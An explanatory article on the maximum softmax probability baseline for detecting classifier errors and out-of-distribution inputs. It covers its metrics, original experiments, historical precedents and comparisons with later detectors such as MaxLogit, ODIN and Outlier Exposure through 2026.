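# Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability baseline and the practice of trying simple methods first

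## The method and the original experiments

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline is a simple way to guess when a machine-learning classifier has made a mistake. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example by labeling a photograph "cat" or "truck", or a film review "favorable" or "unfavorable". Most neural-network classifiers assign a probability to every class and pick the class with the highest one. The baseline uses that probability as a score. The system accepts predictions with high scores and flags inputs with low scores, perhaps for a person to look at.

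Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the maximum softmax probability on images, text and speech. Dan Hendrycks was then at the University of Chicago and Kevin Gimpel at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. They released the paper in October 2016 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. They worried that classifiers tend to fail silently. For example, a medical model may give a confident diagnosis when it should pass the case to a doctor. They called their method a baseline, meaning a simple method that a new one must beat to justify its complexity, and they hoped that other researchers would beat it.

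### From logits to a score

A neural-network classifier ends its computation with one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. If z_k is the logit for class k and x is the input, then

p(y=k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

and the MSP is the largest of these values, max_k p(y=k | x).

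Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the top class gets a probability of 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.94. For a different input, the logits might be 2, 1 and 0.5. The exponentials are then about 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6, and the MSP is only 0.63. With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts the first prediction and flags the second. Raising the threshold catches more mistakes but also flags more correct predictions. The method needs no retraining, and it needs extra data only to choose the threshold.

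Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a small change in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. In the second example, raising the top logit from 2 to 3 increases the MSP from 0.63 to 0.82. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three leaves every probability unchanged. The MSP therefore discards the absolute size of the logits, which a later score, MaxLogit, uses directly.

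Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that uses all the class probabilities instead of only the largest. It measures how far the distribution is from uniform. Its results were close to those of the MSP, and they kept the simpler score.

### Two kinds of trouble

The paper applies the score to two problems. Misclassification detection means telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones on inputs like those in its training data, such as detecting that a digit classifier has misread a sloppy handwritten 3 as an 8. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs from a different distribution than the training data, such as a letter of the alphabet shown to the same digit classifier. Neither problem is a special case of the other, since a classifier can misread an ordinary digit, and a speech recognizer may correctly transcribe a recording with noise that was absent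 from its training data.

It is less obvious why the MSP should help detect OOD inputs. Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the model knows, even when the picture shows none of them, so the score works only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs happen to produce a flatter distribution. A more direct approach would model p(x), how likely the input itself is, and flag unlikely inputs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its experiments showed that modeling p(x) is not necessarily needed.

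### How to grade a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate but useless. Any detector also needs a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported two measures that cover all thresholds.

The main metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of positives that the detector correctly flags against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a classifier gave three right answers with scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two wrong answers with scores of 0.90 and 0.60. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong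 answer, the right answer scores higher in all but one, 0.80 against 0.90, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Chance gives 50%, and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

The other measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). If errors are the positives, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that are flagged. In the example, the detector first flags the lowest score, the error at 0.60, so precision starts at 100%. To reach the other error, at 0.90, it must also flag the right answer at 0.80, and precision falls to two in three. Averaging precision over the two errors, a common way to compute the area, gives 83% again, by coincidence.

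If the classifier instead has ten right answers at each of the three scores and the same two errors, the ordering is as good as before and the AUROC is still 83%. But reaching the error at 0.90 now means flagging ten right answers first, so precision there drops to 2 in 12 and the AUPR falls to 58%. The chance level also changes. Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) explains that a random detector's AUPR equals the share of positives in the data, which is 0.5 when the two groups are equal in size but 0.09 when there are ten negatives for every positive. An AUPR means little without that figure, and Hendrycks and Gimpel printed it beside every result.

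Hendrycks and Gimpel added the AUPR because, they wrote, the AUROC is not ideal when positives and negatives differ greatly in number, and the AUPR adjusts for this. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, refute the common belief that the AUPR is the better measure whenever one group is rare. They prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbors in the ranking raises the AUROC by the same amount, while the AUPR rises more for corrections near the top. A reviewer who has time to check only the most suspicious predictions therefore has a reason to prefer the AUPR for errors, but the rarity of errors is not in itself a reason.

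### Finding wrong answers

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MSP on a range of vision and text tasks. The vision datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small color pictures in 10 and 100 classes). For text, they classified IMDB film reviews, newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories, and tagged parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and on Twitter. The models ranged from a linear classifier over averaged word vectors to a 40-layer image network. For each task, they split the test predictions into right and wrong and measured how well the MSP separated the two groups.

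| Task | Classifier's error rate (%) | AUROC (%) | AUPR for errors (chance level) (%) | Mean MSP of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69 | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96 | 93 | 43 (5) | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 | 62 (21) | 66 |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 36 (12) | 74 |
| Newsgroups, 15 subjects | 7.31 | 89 | 42 (7.3) | 53 |
| Reuters, 6 subjects | 2.53 | 89 | 35 (2.5) | 77 |
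| Reuters, 40 subjects | 7.55 | 91 | 45 (7.6) | 62 |
| *Wall Street Journal* tagging | 3.68 | 96 | 51 (3.7) | 71 |
| Twitter tagging | 12.59 | 89 | 53 (13) | 69 |

The AUROC is far above chance in every case, but the AUPR is less impressive. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC is 93 and the AUPR only 43, because wrong answers are so rare that even a small fraction of right answers with low scores greatly reduces precision. That AUPR is still more than eight times the chance level. Although CIFAR-100 has a lower AUROC than CIFAR-10, its AUPR is higher, mostly because its error rate is four times as high.

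Speech is missing from the table because transcriptions usually vary in how many mistakes they contain, rather than being simply right or wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore tested only OOD detection on speech.

### Finding unfamiliar inputs

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave each classifier data unlike its training data. They tested the CIFAR classifiers on photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset and on random noise. They tested the digit classifier on letters, handwritten characters from other alphabets, black-and-white CIFAR images and noise, and the film-review classifier on product reviews. For the news and newsgroup classifiers, they left some subjects out of training and used those as the OOD data.

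The AUROC was 95 for separating CIFAR-10 images from SUN scenes, 91 for CIFAR-100 against the same scenes, and 95 for film reviews against product reviews. It was 99 for digits against uniform noise, and between 98 and 100 for clean speech against speech mixed with the sounds of airports, cars or restaurants. Other results were much weaker. The AUROC was 75 for held-out newsgroup subjects. For a tagger trained on newswire, it was 80 on tweets and only 61 on weblogs, not far above the 50 expected by chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs resemble newswire unusually closely, and the tagger gave its weblog predictions an average probability of 93%.

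Closeness to the training data only partly explains the results. The digit classifier separated digits from Gaussian noise less well (90) than from handwritten characters in other alphabets (96), even though the noise looks nothing like a digit. Detection depends on how the network responds to an input, which need not match how strange the input looks to a person.

The speech result also required an adjustment. The recognizer's output includes a "blank" symbol, which it predicts with high confidence at most moments. The blank would have dominated the score, so Hendrycks and Gimpel dropped its logit before computing the softmax. Although the baseline is simple, applying it here required knowing what the network's outputs meant.

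### Overconfident and still useful

The noise experiment shows most clearly how a probability that is wrong as an estimate of accuracy can still be useful for detection. Gaussian noise contains no digit, yet the MNIST classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%, which is badly misleading as the chance of being right. But most real digits got even higher probabilities, so a real digit outscored a noise image about nine times in ten. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all, or rescaling them to lie between 0.9 and 1, would leave it unchanged.

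The wrong CIFAR-10 predictions had an average maximum softmax probability of 80%. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the noise result, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in ten of the predictions to which it assigns 90% probability. The AUROC for detecting errors was still 93, because correct predictions generally had higher probabilities.

Users of the method therefore have to choose the threshold from data. A cutoff of 50% would accept most of the noise images as digits. A good cutoff for that classifier is well above 90%, and it may differ for another classifier.

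The softmax probabilities can also differ between networks trained on the same task. In the first version of the paper, dated October 7, 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that their CIFAR-10 classifier gave Gaussian noise an average maximum probability of 98%, with an AUROC of 84 for detecting the noise. In the later version, the average was 77% and the AUROC was 97. They used the same score in both versions, but the later network was wider and trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 31. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from SUN scenes rose from 80 to 91. Error detection hardly changed, with an AUROC of 93 in both versions on CIFAR-10 and a rise from 86 to 87 on CIFAR-100. The out-of-distribution results therefore depend on the network as well as the score, so a rival method tested on a better network could look better than it is.

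Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compare any new detector with the softmax probabilities from their own classifiers, on several datasets and architectures, rather than try to match the paper's exact numbers. They also asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy alongside the detection results, because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for detecting errors.

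### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel then present a method that outperforms their baseline. They wanted to show that there was room for improvement and that the inner layers of a network hold information which the final probabilities lack.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, the abnormality module, adds a decoder and a scorer to a classifier. The decoder reconstructs the input from what the network has computed, and the scorer uses the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction to rate how normal the input is. Hendrycks and Gimpel first train the classifier and decoder on ordinary data, then freeze those layers. They then train the scorer on clean training examples, labeled normal, and on copies with added noise, labeled abnormal.

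Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the module on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded English speech, with a network that identifies the speech sound at the center of a short window of audio. The module was trained on white, pink and brown noise, which are artificial hisses and rumbles, and tested on recordings of real places and Chinese speech. Averaged over these tests, the AUROC was 80 for the MSP and 97 for the module. With restaurant noise, the MSP scored 68 and the module 95. With Chinese speech, the scores were 79 and 90. On handwritten digits, the MSP averaged 93 and the module reached 100.

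In the earlier speech experiment, which used a different network, the MSP alone had reached 97 over all the unfamiliar audio together. Noise more than doubled that network's transcription errors, and its probabilities dropped accordingly. Noise barely affected the network in the module's test, which mislabeled 29.69% of clean frames and 30.43% of distorted ones, so there was little drop in confidence for the MSP to detect. Missing such harmless noise matters little to someone who wants to know when predictions are unreliable, but someone who wants to know that the microphone has moved to a restaurant needs the module. The module was also trained on noisy examples, though of a different kind from the test noise, and the MSP had none. The experiment shows that the baseline leaves information unused, but not how much of the gain came from reconstruction and how much from training on noisy examples.

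### Earlier uses of confidence thresholds

Rejecting low-confidence predictions was an old idea by 2016. C. K. Chow studied it in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to it in 1970. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate Chow's rule, which is to decline to answer if the largest probability of any class given the observation falls below a threshold. The chance of error on an observation is one minus that largest probability, so the rule rejects the observations most likely to be misclassified, and it is optimal if the probabilities are exact. The MSP baseline has the same form. Hellman and Raviv assume, however, that every observation comes from one of the listed classes and that the relevant probabilities are known. A neural network only estimates them, and an OOD input may belong to no listed class. *Machine Learning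 with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of methods that can abstain, traces its subject to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman.

Speech researchers used closely related scores in the 1990s. In *A Phone-Dependent Confidence Measure for Utterance Rejection*, Rivlin, Cohen and colleagues (1996) averaged the probabilities of the recognized speech sounds and applied one threshold to reject utterances that were outside the system's domain or contained words outside its vocabulary. On spoken company names, the version that corrected for the length of each sound did about as well as a common method that sometimes required more computation. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, Gillick, Ito and Young treated confidence as the probability that a recognized word is correct and combined several predictors to estimate it.

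In 1999 Williams and Renals compared several confidence measures in *Confidence Measures from Local Posterior Probability Estimates*. They too explained the area under the ROC curve as the chance of ordering a random pair correctly. One measure, the average log-probability of the recognized sounds, had an area of 0.75 on words from broadcast news, and rejecting the least confident tenth of those words cut the error rate by 11.6% in relative terms. On clean dictated business news the same measure had an area of 0.69, and rejecting words brought no net benefit because the recognizer made few errors and the threshold rejected too many correctly recognized words.

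The nearest precedent is *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (1992), in which Garris and Wilson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied the reading of hand-printed digits on 2,100 forms. One of their methods rejected an answer when the network's largest output fell below a threshold. Accuracy was 94% with every answer accepted, and sending the least confident 15% to a human typist raised accuracy on the rest to 98%. They also trained a second neural network to decide which answers to reject from all ten outputs, and expected it to do better. It matched the threshold at rejection rates up to 15% and did slightly worse beyond that, even though its training examples came from the same forms they tested it on. Garris and Wilson concluded that the nine smaller outputs added almost no information about errors, and that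 a better rejection network would need information the classifier had not already filtered, such as the original input features.

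## Later comparisons and the limits of the score

Chow's rule, which is optimal when a classifier's probabilities are exact, helps explain why Garris and Wilson's simple threshold was so hard to beat. A user can also apply the rule to set the threshold. If an error costs $100 and a human check costs $5, accepting a prediction costs $100 × (1 − MSP) on average, so the system should request a check whenever the MSP is below 0.95.

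Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) adds that the error rate can be calculated from the share of inputs rejected at each threshold, so a user with correct probabilities could find the remaining errors without labeled examples. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that a threshold on expected loss is also optimal when the user sets a target risk instead of costs.

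Real networks only estimate the probabilities. Overstating them all in the same way leaves the order of the scores unchanged, but uneven errors can change it. If "cat" at 0.9 is right 80% of the time and "truck" at 0.9 is right 95% of the time, a single threshold still treats them alike. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

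### Why new classes break the guarantee

Chow's rule also requires every input to belong to a known class. Suppose a classifier has learned only dogs and cats, and it receives a photograph that is 90% likely to show a fox, 9% a dog and 1% a cat. Even a perfect classifier of dogs and cats would rescale the last two figures to sum to one and give "dog" a probability of 0.9. A blurry photograph that is 60% likely to show a dog and 40% a cat gets only 0.6. The MSP therefore flags the blurry photograph first, although "dog" is wrong 91% of the time for the probable fox and 40% of the time for the blurry photograph.

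Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a system that should reject both likely errors and unfamiliar inputs. If the probabilities are exact, it rejects an input x when

a · (1 − MSP) + b · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c

where a, b and c depend on the costs and on how many inputs the system may reject. The ratio compares how likely the input is under the unfamiliar distribution with how likely it is under the training distribution. With b = 0 this is Chow's rule, but otherwise the system needs the ratio, which the softmax probabilities do not contain. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that whatever threshold a user picks for the MSP, there are cases with one unseen class where it disagrees with the best rule. These are worst cases, and only experiments can show how often real images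 behave like the fox.

### MaxLogit

Hendrycks found a more common problem when he moved from ten classes to a thousand. Large datasets contain many classes that look alike, and a classifier may split its probability between them even when the image resembles the training data. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed skipping the softmax and using the largest logit as the score, which they called MaxLogit, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.

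Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes receives a photograph of a dog that could be either of two similar breeds. Both breeds get a logit of 12 and every other class gets 0. The two breeds share nearly all the probability, so the MSP is 0.50. An unfamiliar image gets a logit of 7 for one class and 0 for the rest. Its MSP is 0.52, so the MSP ranks it as more normal than the dog. MaxLogit ranks the two correctly because it gives the dog a score of 12 and the unfamiliar image a score of 7.

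Replacing the MSP with MaxLogit made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes. The average AUROC was 90.08 for the MSP and 90.22 for MaxLogit. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0 to 85.8. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72 to 98. On photographs of scenes from new categories, which are closer to what a deployed system would encounter, it rose only from 61 to 64. MaxLogit also suits photographs with several labels, such as a street with both a car and a dog, because softmax raises one label's probability only by lowering others. On one such dataset, applying a softmax to the outputs lowered the AUROC by 19.6%.

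The dog example also shows a drawback of MaxLogit. If the classifier cannot tell the two breeds apart, its answer is wrong about half the time, and a system meant to catch errors should flag it. MaxLogit does not flag it, although the MSP does. Which score is better therefore depends on whether the user wants to find unfamiliar classes or wrong answers.

### Comparing detectors on every kind of failure

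By the early 2020s, separate groups of researchers were working on misclassification, OOD inputs and uncertainty, each with its own tests. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared the groups' methods directly. Most of these researchers said they wanted to stop classifiers from failing silently, so Jaeger and colleagues graded every method on how well it did this.

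They used the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. The AURC is the average risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. The five predictions in the AUROC example had scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the third and fifth were wrong. Accepting them one at a time, from the highest score down, gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The AURC is the average of these, 0.197.

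Unlike the AUROC, the AURC also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. If a better classifier gave the same scores but got the fifth answer right, the AURC would improve to 0.157, but the AUROC would fall from 83% to 50% because the easiest error to detect would be gone. Something similar happened with ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. ConfidNet had beaten a softmax baseline with dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the probabilities. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout baseline had the better AURC on the ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets.

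Jaeger and colleagues compared the MSP with entropy, several dropout scores, MaxLogit, ConfidNet, two other methods that learn a confidence score during training, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The datasets included wildlife photographs, medical images, house numbers, and the CIFAR pictures. They tested the methods on ordinary test images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unseen varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes.

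None of the methods from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this range. On ordinary wildlife photographs, with a convolutional network, the AURC (multiplied by 1,000) was 62 for the MSP, 53 for the version with dropout, 90 for MaxLogit and 143 for ConfidNet. The dropout version ran the network 50 times per image, so not all of the softmax baselines needed little computation. There were also exceptions on individual datasets, such as one set of medical images where ConfidNet's AURC was 5.0, about half the plain MSP's 10.1.

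New classes were the main exception. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance scored 222 on new classes from Tiny ImageNet, against 255 for the MSP, where lower is better. On unseen varieties of known classes, the Mahalanobis distance scored 158 and the MSP 70. A detector that is good at spotting new classes may therefore be poor at judging whether the classifier is right about known ones.

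Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic had weakened the baseline. When one logit is far above the rest, its probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. At the usual 32-bit precision, this happens once the top logit leads by about 17. Many predictions then tie, and the score can no longer rank them. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had this problem with 82% of its predictions. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 85.9 at 32-bit precision and 94.9 at 64-bit. The convolutional network on the same data scored 93.7 at both precisions. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax also reduces the problem. When a new method beats the MSP on a transformer, part of the difference may therefore be due to rounding.

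### New classes without a change of style

Jaeger and colleagues' result left open whether newer detectors were clearly better at finding new classes. Test sets for this usually come from a different source than the training data, so a detector can score well by noticing a change in photographic style. To remove that shortcut, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a test set of 31,807 images from 637 new classes, taken from the same larger collection as the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The researchers excluded classes that overlapped with the standard ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six more checking the images.

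They then tested nine detectors, including the MSP, on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for six of them. OpenImage-O is an older test set from a different source. In failure detection, a detector should also flag familiar images that the network misclassifies.

| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
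| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

On the older set, the best detector was ASH-B, which removes much of the activity in a late layer of the network. It beat the MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B was slightly worse than the MSP, and no detector beat the MSP by more than 0.9 points. The MSP performed best in failure detection.

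MaxLogit can do better than maximum softmax probability at finding new classes but worse at finding failures, even though an image from a new class also counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues explained this by comparing how the two scores rank each group of images. The rankings of new-class images were almost identical. MaxLogit's advantage came from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier got wrong, as with the two dog breeds. This helps in a new-class test, where all familiar images should score high, but hurts in failure detection, where misclassified images should score low.

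The newer detectors also reacted more strongly to changes of style. Zooming in on one ostrich photograph left the classifier's answer unchanged and its confidence at 98%, still higher than its confidence on 95% of the new-class images. ViM, which combines logits with internal features, ranked the original photograph above 99% of those images but the zoomed version above only 62%. When Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on separating new classes from artistic renditions of known ones, every detector did worse than chance, and the MSP came closest to chance, at 48.0.

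### Where complex detectors win

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison of about 40 methods, some of which clearly beat the MSP. It divides the unfamiliar images into "near" sets, which are hard to tell from the training data, and easier "far" sets. With a standard ImageNet network, the far AUROC was 85.2 for the MSP and 95.7 for ASH. For CIFAR-10, it was 90.7 for the MSP and 96.6 for a method that also trains the network to recognize rotated images.

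Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to give flat probabilities on an extra set of unrelated images, raised the near AUROC from 80.3 to 88.3 on CIFAR-100 and from 88.0 to 94.8 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues note that the training outliers resembled one of the near test sets, so a user would need a fair idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

No method was best in every test. ASH scored only 78.5 on the far images for CIFAR-10, 12 points below the MSP, and it did much worse on transformers. On the near images for a 200-class version of ImageNet, only three of 32 other methods beat the MSP's 83.3. The best was Outlier Exposure at 84.8, and another was temperature scaling, which computes the MSP after dividing the logits by a constant.

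These results are more consistent with those of Yang and colleagues than they first appear. The large gains on ImageNet are mostly on far images, which often differ from the training data in style as well as content. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes to the images counted as familiar, most detectors lost more than ten points on near images, and the MSP's score fell from 76.0 to 60.8. Some complex detectors still had a large lead on far images, where GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, scored 83.5 and the MSP 72.3. But Zhang and colleagues tested only whether an image belonged to a known class, so their results do not show which detector catches the most wrong answers.

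### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that no score taken from an ordinary classifier can reliably detect new classes, because the classifier learns only what separates its training classes. A network trained on cats and dogs may classify an airplane as a cat with high confidence if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The MSP measures how uncertain the classifier is between cat and dog, not whether the picture shows either animal.

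Li and colleagues show that a classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some familiar images contain several objects and could correctly take more than one label. The classifier is unsure about these images, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60. Unfamiliar photographs of striped textures got scores as confident as those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

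Using a network's internal features does not necessarily help. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance got an AUROC of 54. They also trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

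They also reject the usual remedies. Outlier Exposure improved most of their tests for new classes, but it cut accuracy on restyled or corrupted images of known classes by more than 10%. An extra "none of the above" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. Modeling how likely each input is under the training data is not enough, because the best detector also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like. This is the same missing ratio as in Narasimhan and colleagues' rule.

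Li and colleagues' argument is a convincing reason not to expect guarantees for new classes, but it has less force against the MSP as a detector of errors. Flagging a photograph with several plausible labels is a false alarm for someone looking for new classes. The classifier may well have given that photograph the wrong label, though, so half of their complaint describes an advantage for someone looking for errors. Jaeger and colleagues had in effect blamed the evaluation instead, arguing that if the purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes, researchers should not grade detectors on whether the data come from a different distribution.

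The MSP still misses a confidently mislabeled airplane, which is an error under either definition. The failure-detection results suggest that such errors are too rare on the usual test sets to erase the MSP's lead over other scores, but the MSP can lead and still miss many errors. Li and colleagues themselves describe the MSP as still highly competitive and recommend pretraining on many classes as a useful but incomplete improvement.

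### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps finding better scores for detecting new classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces LogitGap, which had a better average result on ImageNet than the MSP, MaxLogit and several other scores when compared under the OpenOOD rules. The advantage of logits seems to be smaller when there is little training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that logit scores tended to beat softmax scores only slightly on CIFAR-10, and suggests softmax as a substitute that takes little compute in that setting.

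The simple approach also remains competitive with methods that change how the classifier is trained. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained the same small network with four different objectives on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes. Ordinary training, scored with the MSP or entropy, gave the most consistent detection overall, although other objectives were competitive in some settings. They chose between the two scores using separate validation data. They did not test detectors such as ASH, so the result is stronger evidence for ordinary training than for the MSP over its strongest rivals.

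The conflict between detecting new classes and detecting errors persists. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, still treats the MSP as a reference point and cites earlier work showing that many detectors that beat the MSP on OOD inputs are worse than it at separating right from wrong answers on familiar inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) starts its study of plant-disease images with the MSP, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes it among the baselines for a new detector.

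According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the MSP and established alternatives do well when the training images are varied, as in CIFAR and ImageNet, but do worse when the images all come from one domain, such as medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection photos.

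## How the paper influenced a research field

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, appeared in June 2016, four months before Hendrycks and Gimpel released their baseline. It described five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One was distribution shift, which occurs when a system receives inputs unlike its training data. Amodei and his colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on such inputs and can detect when it is performing badly.

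Amodei and colleagues reviewed several approaches, such as reweighting the training examples to resemble the new data, modeling how likely the inputs are, and estimating a model's error rate from unlabeled data. They did not discuss simply putting a threshold on the classifier's own confidence. As an experiment, they suggested building a speech recognizer that stays well calibrated on noisy and accented speech. They wrote that a single method that worked on speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision would inspire confidence.

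Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems* twice in their first paragraph and tested one method on noisy speech, film reviews and images. But they solved an easier problem. Amodei and colleagues had asked for estimates of how well a model performs on new inputs, while the MSP only ranks inputs by how suspicious they are.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also made the problem easy for others to work on. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers often used low-quality or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets, so anyone with a CIFAR-10 classifier could treat photographs from another dataset as the unfamiliar inputs without labeling anything new. They also published their code, named two standard metrics, and provided a baseline that needs only the classifier's existing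 outputs. With their abnormality module, they showed that this baseline could be beaten.

Hendrycks co-wrote the survey. The term it credits to the 2016 paper was not entirely new, since *Concrete Problems* had already mentioned "methods for detecting out-of-distribution failures".

### Successors and shared benchmarks

Eight months after the baseline, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced the detector ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN changes the MSP in two ways. First, it divides the logits by a temperature of up to 1,000 before the softmax. This makes the probabilities almost equal, and the small remaining differences depend on how far the top logit is above the average logit. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.94 normally and 0.3341 at a temperature of 1,000. Second, ODIN changes each pixel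 slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the MSP also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images from one dataset, while ODIN accepted only 4.3%. On a second network, ODIN reduced the figure less, from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang and colleagues wrote that they followed Hendrycks and Gimpel's setting in choosing unfamiliar datasets. But they tuned ODIN on 1,000 images held out from each of those datasets, which gave it an advantage over the MSP.

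Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) avoided this kind of tuning in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Their method trains the classifier on ordinary labeled examples (x, y) and on unrelated examples x′, such as varied pictures from the web. It minimizes the average of

−log p(y | x) + λ · [−(1/k) Σ_c log p(c | x′)]

where k is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right class a low probability. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, an even spread costs 2.30, while giving one class 91% and the others 1% each costs 4.15. After training, the detection score is still the MSP.

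Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC from 89.3 to 97.8 for CIFAR-10, from 66.5 to 90.6 for a scene classifier, and from 61.6 to 89.3 for a film review classifier. The improvement depended on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorized the distortion and got no better at detecting other unfamiliar images.

By September 2019, out-of-distribution detection was a visible topic at the International Conference on Learning Representations, two years after Hendrycks and Gimpel published their paper there. Okamoto's (2019) slides, *ICLR2020の分布外検知速報* ("Quick report on out-of-distribution detection at ICLR 2020"), list at least seven submissions with "out-of-distribution" in their titles.

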